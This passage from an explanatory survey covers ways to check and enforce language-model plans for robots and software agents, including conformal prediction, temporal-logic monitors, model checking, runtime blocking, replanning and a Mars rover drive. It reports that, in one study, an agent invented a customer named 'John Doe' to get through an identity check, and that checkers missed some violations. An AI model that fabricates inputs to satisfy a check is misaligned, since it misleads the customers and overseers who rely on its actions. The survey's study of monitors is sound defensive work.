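The theorem also assumes that the initial observations are correct. If the camera misidentifies the tape as spanner1 at the start, that false fact enters the store of observations, and a plan that relies on it passes the final check. The separation keeps predictions from being treated as facts, but it doesn't detect false observations.

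In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the method solved 98.7% of 134 test tasks, averaged over six categories. The best earlier system reached 98.3%, a gap too small to show which is better. Removing the final check had a clearer effect, raising the failure rate from 2% to 9%. The 98.7% also depends on learning from failures over several rounds, since the first round reached only 88%. In ScienceWorld, a text environment for science experiments, the method scored 58.6 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 54.8 for the best earlier system. Qu doesn't report how many queries the agent made or how often it refused to commit, so the extra soundness can't be weighed against its drawbacks.

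### When to ask a person

Sometimes looking doesn't help because the request is ambiguous. If someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, only the person knows which one they mean. A robot that always asks is safe but tiresome. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system designed to ask only as often as needed to meet a chosen error rate.

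KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each label a probability. These probabilities may be very inaccurate, so KnowNo corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that needs a set of past cases with known answers.

Take 99 such calibration cases and a target error rate of 10%. For each case, compute a score of one minus the probability that the model gave the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. With N cases and an error rate of ε, the threshold q is the score at position

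⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

In a new case, KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7, which makes the cut-off a probability of 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options stay, so the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl stays, and the robot goes ahead with it.

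If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the 90 lowest at least 90% of the time, and in those cases the correct option passes the cut-off. This guarantee does not depend on the quality of the language model. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards options D and E. It still reached the target in their test, but only by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the better model.

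### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee holds on average across calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 calibration cases, about one set in a hundred is so unrepresentative that the correct option is kept in at most about 82% of new cases. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for whole tasks.

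The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of request. If 5% of requests involve the microwave, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still meet a 10% error target. *CompCPZ* (2026) reduces this problem by calibrating separately for each type of robot action, but each type then needs its own data. With eight or fewer calibration cases, the formula for a 10% target gives a position one past the last score. There is then no threshold, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask.

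The 90% guarantee covers all tasks, including those where the robot asks for help, so the robot may be right less often when it acts alone. Suppose it asks for help on 60 out of 100 tasks and the person always gives the right answer. All ten permitted errors could then fall among the other 40 tasks, and the robot would be right on only 75% of them. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that accuracy when acting alone is the more useful figure and develops a guarantee for it.

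The same paper points out that generated answers may not include the correct one. If the correct answer is among the candidates in only 85% of the calibration cases, no threshold can achieve 90% coverage. KnowNo avoids this problem with its fifth option, which counts as correct when the right step is missing from the other four. The person then has to supply that step.

Above all, the guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the calibration cases. If those came from a kitchen with plastic and metal bowls, the guarantee does not apply to a workshop, or to the same kitchen once it has glass bowls.

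### Plans with several steps

If errors are independent, a 90% guarantee for each step gives only about a 35% guarantee for a ten-step task. The steps also aren't independent samples from the same distribution, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole task as one calibration case. They record the model's probability for the correct action at every step and keep only the lowest. For example, a three-step task with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 counts as 0.4, so its score is 0.6. They then find the threshold as before and use the same cut-off at every step. If the lowest probability in a new task passes the cut-off, all the others do too, so the guarantee covers the whole task. The drawback is that the hardest step sets the cut-off for every step, which makes the robot ask more often. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a successor that also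 fine-tunes the language model, calibrates on whole missions in the same way.

The table shows the two tests on real robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's partly hidden preferences. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled ambiguous requests.

| Test and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
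| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | In 92% of trials |
| Sorting, never asks | – | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | In 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asks | – | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo's plans met the target success rate both times, but in the kitchen the task completion rate was nine percentage points below it. The guarantee assumes that the robot can execute the chosen action, and sometimes it couldn't. KnowNo also asked for help often, though less often than a simpler method that keeps the most probable options until their probabilities add up to a set total. For the same planning success, that method asked for help in 81% of the kitchen trials and all of the sorting trials.

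The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the language model accurately describes the objects. If the text wrongly lists a spanner at location2, the model may assign high confidence to having bob pick it up, and KnowNo won't request help.

*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures uncertainty in perception separately from uncertainty in the plan. If the perception score for a scene is too low, the robot looks again before it plans, which might well reveal the tape. In driving and navigation tests, this approach and some extra training on reliable examples made the results up to 40% less variable and raised the probability of meeting the task's rules by up to 5%.

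Their score is supposed to be a lower bound on the probability that the model has identified the objects correctly. For each image, they choose the cut-off that leaves only the most probable label, then find the corresponding error rate. But conformal prediction's guarantee holds only for an error rate fixed before seeing the new image, and this rate is chosen afterwards to fit the image, so the score is better treated as an estimate.

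### Checking the translation of an instruction

A robot can recognise every object and still do the wrong thing because it misunderstood the order of events or which object the user meant. Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, address this with LIMP, which translates instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. Suppose a user wants the robot to take a green toy to the whiteboard in front of it and to watch out for another robot. LIMP's formula is

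F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E)))

where F means "at some point from now on", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A is being near the toy, B is picking it up, C is being near the whiteboard, D is being near the other robot and E is putting the toy down. A program turns the formula into a chain of stages and translates them back into English by fixed rules. The user can correct any mistakes before the robot moves.

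Vision-language models then find every toy, whiteboard and robot in images recorded earlier. LIMP uses their positions on a 3D map to select the ones that fit the description, such as the whiteboard in front of the toy. Finally, a planner uses this map to produce movements that satisfy the formula.

Small differences in meaning are easy to miss in such a formula. This one requires the robot to be away from the other robot only when it reaches the whiteboard, but the user presumably wants it to keep clear the whole way. LIMP's path planner happens to be stricter than the formula because it treats the area around the other robot as an obstacle.

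Quartey and colleagues tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments, using GPT-4 without user corrections. On 39 instructions that combined a required order with spatial descriptions, 79% of LIMP's plans were right, compared with 38% both for a language model that chose the steps directly and for one that wrote code. But on 25 instructions with complicated wording, LIMP got 76% right and the direct method got 96%. The formal translation seems to help when the order and constraints are hard to follow, but it can introduce errors when they aren't.

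Letting the user correct the formula improved the results within a few messages. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the same kind of translation.

The planner's guarantee holds for the formula and the map. LIMP lets users inspect the recognised objects on the map but not correct wrong ones interactively. It also assumes that nothing has moved since the robot recorded the images. If someone has wheeled the whiteboard into another room, the robot will take the toy to where the whiteboard used to be, and the plan will still satisfy the formula on the map.

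## Enforcing rules and replanning during execution

A plan that passes every check before a robot starts moving can still go wrong if the room changes afterwards. For example, the robot may take a toy to where the whiteboard used to be. A system can also check each action against the current state just before the robot performs it.

A system can check the whole plan before execution, check each action during execution, or do both. Checking the whole plan in advance can stop a mistake before anything irreversible happens, but the checker needs the complete plan and has to predict every state. Checking one action at a time also works when a model chooses actions as it goes, but the checker can't examine actions the model hasn't proposed yet. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and counted 15 that check before execution and eight that check during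 it.

### From a rule to an automaton

Both kinds of checker often test rules instead of full validity. Suppose the owner of bob's workshop knows that the path is one-way and makes a rule: never leave a location while a needed spanner lies there. A useable spanner counts as needed if bob is carrying fewer useable spanners than there are loose nuts. In temporal logic, the rule is

G(needed → X ¬walk)

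G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and X means "at the next step". The record of an execution alternates between what bob observes and what he does, so the formula means that whenever bob observes a needed spanner where he is standing, his next action isn't walking away.

A program can turn such a formula into an automaton, a simple machine with a few states that reads the record one entry at a time:

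| Current state | Next entry | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Needed spanner here | Hold |
| Free | Anything else | Free |
| Hold | Bob walks | Violated |
| Hold | Any other action | Free |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

For the six-action plan in which bob uses spanner2 twice, the automaton starts in Free, switches to Hold when bob sees spanner2 at location1, and returns to Free when he picks it up. At location2 he sees spanner1 while carrying one spanner for two loose nuts, so the automaton switches to Hold again. Action 4 is a walk, which moves it to Violated. VAL rejects the same plan only at action 6, two steps after the mistake.

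One pass through the automaton is enough to check a list of actions. A program with branches can run in many ways, so a model checker searches every combination of program point and automaton state that some run can reach. If none of them contains Violated, no run breaks the rule. A runtime monitor tracks the current state of the same automaton and blocks any proposed action that would lead to Violated.

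### Obeying the rule without reaching the goal

If the monitor has the correct state and every action has to pass its check, bob never leaves a needed spanner behind. On the two-nut task, a program that picks at random among the applicable actions reaches the goal one time in four without the monitor and every time with it, because walking past a spanner is the only way into a dead end. The rule would also have helped when the camera mistook a strip of tape for spanner1, since bob would have had to take the spare from the shed before setting off.

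The rule works so well because its author knew where the dead ends were. Blocking actions does not by itself guarantee that bob reaches the goal. If the model that controls bob keeps outputting the action to walk on, the monitor blocks it every time and bob stays at location1 forever. On the task with three nuts and two spanners, bob can obey the rule and still leave a nut loose.

Perception errors can make the monitor too strict or too lenient. Suppose the camera mistakes the tape at location1 for a spanner, while two real spanners lie at location2. The monitor won't let bob leave the tape, and he can't pick it up as a spanner, so he is stuck, although walking on would have led to a valid plan. If the camera overlooks a real spanner, the monitor lets bob walk past it.

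A rule is a *safety property* if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Bob's record up to action 4 is such a beginning, so a monitor can step in just before the rule is broken. The goal "both nuts are eventually tight" isn't a safety property, because however long bob has waited, he might still tighten them later. A monitor that only blocks actions therefore can't enforce it. Blocking also works only if doing nothing is safe, which is true for bob but not for a car in the fast lane.

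### Verifying programs and training on the ones that pass

An early system of this kind checked programs that a language model had written for robots. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, asked GPT-4o-mini for a program that turns a wheeled robot right at an intersection. The program could call functions that look for pedestrians, set the robot's speed or stop it. Fixed conversion rules turned the program into an automaton, and a model checker tested it against the formula

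G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity)

where "publish velocity" means sending the robot a command to drive. The check assumed that a pedestrian could appear or disappear at any moment.

One program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without checking again. The model checker returned a counterexample in which a second pedestrian arrives after the stop. Another program for the same task passed the check. Ordinary tests could easily have missed the fault, because the first program works whenever pedestrians come one at a time.

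The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 100 passing programs. This raised a new driving program's probability of obeying the rules by more than 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent, although adding one good example to the prompt worked about as well. On other robots with different rules, the average improvement was 30 percent. The researchers selected programs only for obeying the rules, and a program that stops and never drives again would satisfy the pedestrian rule.

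The proofs cover each formula only as written. Taken literally, another of the driving rules forbids stopping when there is a stop sign and no pedestrian or car, which may not be what the researchers intended.

Yang and colleagues also proved that verified programs can be joined into longer plans without checking the whole again. The joins themselves must also be safe, an important condition that their abstract leaves out. If one program can end just after the robot sees a pedestrian and the next begins by driving off, the combined plan breaks the rule even though each program satisfies it.

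### Letting users set the rules

Few people can write temporal logic, so VeriPlan, a system for everyday planning (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), uses GPT-4 to translate the user's requirements into formal rules as well as to draft the plan. The system translates the rules back into English so that the user can correct them, and sliders let the user set how strict each rule is. A model checker then tests the plan against the rules and reports any violations to the user and GPT-4.

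In one example, a family counsellor has to escort three people to another room, one at a time. The second person can't be left alone with either the first or the third. A plan that starts with the first person breaks this rule because it leaves the second and third together. The counsellor has to take the second person first and later bring that person back on one of the return trips.

VeriPlan checks complete plans, so it can also test whether everyone eventually arrives, which a monitor couldn't enforce by blocking actions. In a study with 12 participants, VeriPlan improved perceived plan quality, usability and satisfaction. These results reflect participants' opinions of the system. A user can also approve a mistranslated rule or relax one that matters.

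### Checking the workflow before an agent uses it

Many companies build agents with frameworks such as LangGraph, in which the developer defines a graph of permitted steps. A language model may choose which branch to take, but it can't leave the graph. The developer can therefore check every path in advance, even without knowing what the model will write at each step.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from four frameworks. Some of its checks look for design errors, such as an email agent whose branch for ordinary messages drafts a reply but has no link to the sending step. Others test rules like "after drafting an email, have a person review it before drafting another". *Agentproof* compiles each rule into an automaton and searches the pairs of graph steps and automaton states. The same automaton can later serve as a runtime monitor.

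The researchers wrote the 18 test workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes. The tool found design errors in five workflows and a missing human approval step in ten, but these numbers don't show how common such errors are in real products. More usefully, it found a missing email review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not revealed. The checks for design errors raised no false alarms. The check for human approval had a precision of 75%, because it flagged a low-risk workflow that arguably didn't need approval.

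The tool treats every branch as possible, so it may warn about paths that the agent would never take. Xavier and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. One of their checks confirms that every reachable step has some path to the end of the workflow. This rules out one way of getting stuck, but an agent can still reach the end without having completed its task.

### Blocking actions as the agent proposes them

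Runtime enforcement is the most mature of the approaches that Dantas and colleagues reviewed. AgentSpec checks proposed actions against hand-written rules within milliseconds and prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by programming agents. Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the model is writing a tool call. A solver guides the model towards a call that obeys the rules, so the agent gets a permitted action instead of a refusal. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

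ProbGuard tries to predict violations. It learns from past runs how likely each situation is to lead to one and warns when the risk gets too high. In driving tests, it warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms.

That last figure is unusual, because reports of blocked violations often omit the number of valid actions blocked. The number matters because a monitor could prevent every violation by blocking every action. In the household tests by Wu and colleagues, rejecting plans without giving reasons doubled the share of safe tasks the system refused.

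*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents finish a task without breaking any rules. The agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop, under rules such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an order. In the strictest design, the language model behind the agent also checked each proposed action against the rules. The agent could revise a rejected action, but the system let the third proposal through even if the model rejected that too.

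| Model and domain | Success, no checker | Without violations | Success, with checker | Without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet almost no tasks ended in success without a violation. The survey by Dantas and colleagues presents this as its most important finding on enforcement. But the table shows that these small models almost never succeeded within the rules even without a checker, so blocking can't have caused the low success rate. The 94% is also hard to reconcile with the shop results for GPT-OSS-20B, where nearly every successful run with a checker still contained a violation that the checker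 hadn't blocked.

Most of that model's violations in the shop involved invented details. When a customer didn't want to identify themselves, one agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the shop's software accepted it. A language model that checks the proposed call may not flag a plausible name.

Agents in the study also got stuck. In 28 runs, the checker rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those runs succeeded. The checker also sometimes blocked permitted identity checks, but the paper doesn't report how often. The designs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

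### Replanning when the world differs from the plan

An agent whose action is blocked or fails needs another way to the goal. Replanning finds one with a simple loop:

1. Take an action and observe the resulting state.
2. Compare it with the state that the task model predicts.
3. If the rest of the plan no longer works from the observed state, search for a new plan from there.

Suppose bob tries to pick up spanner2 at location1, but it slips out of his hand. The task model predicts that he is carrying it, but the observation shows it on the floor. Simulating the remaining actions from the observed state shows that the plan will fail at the gate. The planner searches again and finds a new plan that starts with picking up the spanner again. If bob had looked only after reaching the gate, no plan would have worked. How often an agent checks the state matters in a domain with dead ends, and many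 language model agents rarely check it.

Not every surprise calls for a new search. If someone borrows a spanner that the plan doesn't use, the remaining actions still work.

With a sound and complete planner, each new plan is valid from the observed state, and a failed search proves that the task model contains no way to continue. But the loop can repeat the same failure. If spanner2 is bolted to the floor and the task model doesn't include this, every new plan will begin with another attempt to pick it up. The system has to correct the model after a failure or limit the number of attempts.

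### Replanning by a software agent

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to agents that use software tools. Because a tool's output is unknown until the tool is called, the task model in their system, CGAP, records only which kinds of information are available, not their values.

Suppose a user wants three weather forecasts: Monday's for both Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's for Nice only. The forecast tool needs coordinates and a date, another tool finds a city's coordinates, and a third works out dates. A program without any language model turns the tools' descriptions into PDDL actions, with required inputs as preconditions and outputs as effects. A language model then turns the request into three goals, one for each forecast. The rest works roughly like this:

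```
repeat, at most 32 times:
    stop if every goal is complete
    if the remaining plan is missing or no longer valid:
        run breadth-first search, up to 2,048 states
        stop if it finds no plan
    have the language model choose one of:
        carry out the next action
        insert up to 4 supporting actions
        stop and ask the user or report a problem
    check the choice
    if it is a permitted call, make it
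    update the facts from the response
```

The search returns a five-action plan with one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. The plan is too short because the task model records only that some coordinates are available, so the coordinates for Paris also satisfy the requirement for Nice. During execution, the language model adds a lookup for Nice and one for Tuesday, for a total of seven calls. The program accepts such additions only if the remaining plan still works. A failed call or a missing output triggers a new search.

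The language model also can't make up the inputs to a tool. It has to point to where each value comes from in the conversation or an earlier response, and a program copies or converts the value. Under this rule, an agent couldn't have looked up "John Doe", because the customer never gave that name.

CGAP's search can fail in two ways. If it explores every reachable state without finding a plan, CGAP reports that no plan exists. Shrestha and colleagues prove that in that case no sequence of calls that passes the checks could fulfil the request. If the search reaches 2,048 states first, CGAP reports only that it hit the limit. The proof applies to the tools as the program has described them, and the study doesn't measure how often CGAP gives either answer.

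The table compares CGAP with an ordinary agent that uses the same model. The ToolSandbox figures measure how closely a run matches a list of milestones, and the other figures are success rates.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-20B | With CGAP | GPT-5 mini | With CGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 52.3 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 47.6% | 58.0% | 60.8% | 66.0% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 34.0% | 52.0% | 56.5% | 62.5% |
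| τ²-bench, retail | 47.4% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 73.7% |

Replacing the search with a language model that wrote the plans lowered the ToolSandbox score by 16.8 points with GPT-OSS-20B. With GPT-5 mini, the search improved scores by at most 4.8 points, so the planner helps less as the model gets better.

A simpler planner that ignores delete effects did about as well as the full search on most tasks. The full search did clearly better only on tasks where one action can undo what another needs. On a simulated phone, for example, an agent has to turn off low-battery mode before it can switch on the mobile connection and send a message. On such tasks, the ordinary agent scored 62.8, the same agent with the dependencies listed in its prompt scored 79.6, and CGAP scored 98.4. People had written these dependencies by hand.

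CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent with GPT-OSS-20B. Its main weakness is that a language model judges whether a call did what the user wanted, and it does so only after the call, so the check can't stop the agent from cancelling the wrong order.

### A generated route on Mars

In December 2025, NASA drove its Perseverance rover along routes that a generative model had planned, the first such drives on another planet. Signals take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover from Earth in real time. Human planners normally mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send them to the rover.

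For these drives, Anthropic's model Claude analyzed orbital images and terrain slope data, then wrote the waypoints in the rover's command language. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on December 8 and 246 metres on December 10.

NASA describes the routes as planned without input from human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers reviewed the routes and made minor changes. They adjusted one stretch after photographs from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor. Sand can end a mission, as it did for the rover Spirit, which got stuck in 2009.

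The rover also steers around obstacles between waypoints by itself. According to *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026), the navigation system has driven most of the rover's journey and computes paths that are safe given the shape of the ground, but shape alone doesn't show where the wheels will slip. The mission combined a check of the whole route with decisions during the drive, and people handled some of the problems that both could miss.

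The two drives show that a general-purpose model can write a route that passes a space agency's checks with few changes, but they provide very little evidence about how often it would do so. Even if the drives were a random sample, two successes out of two would show only that the success rate is at least 22%, at 95% confidence. That rate would also apply to the whole process, including the simulation, the engineers' corrections and the rover's own steering. To judge the model alone, we would need to know how often the simulation or the engineers rejected or changed its waypoints over many drives.

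Perseverance has used another kind of automated planner, the On Board Planner, for much longer. It makes scheduling decisions on the spot to save time and energy, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) describe in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. NASA delivered it to the rover in late 2023, and it has raised the mission's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

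Meta uses LlamaFirewall to check for insecure code, attempts to manipulate an agent, and signs that the agent's reasoning has strayed from the user's goal. Dantas and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of attacks by 90%, to 1.75%, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of staged attacks. The rate for real attacks on Meta's systems could be quite different.
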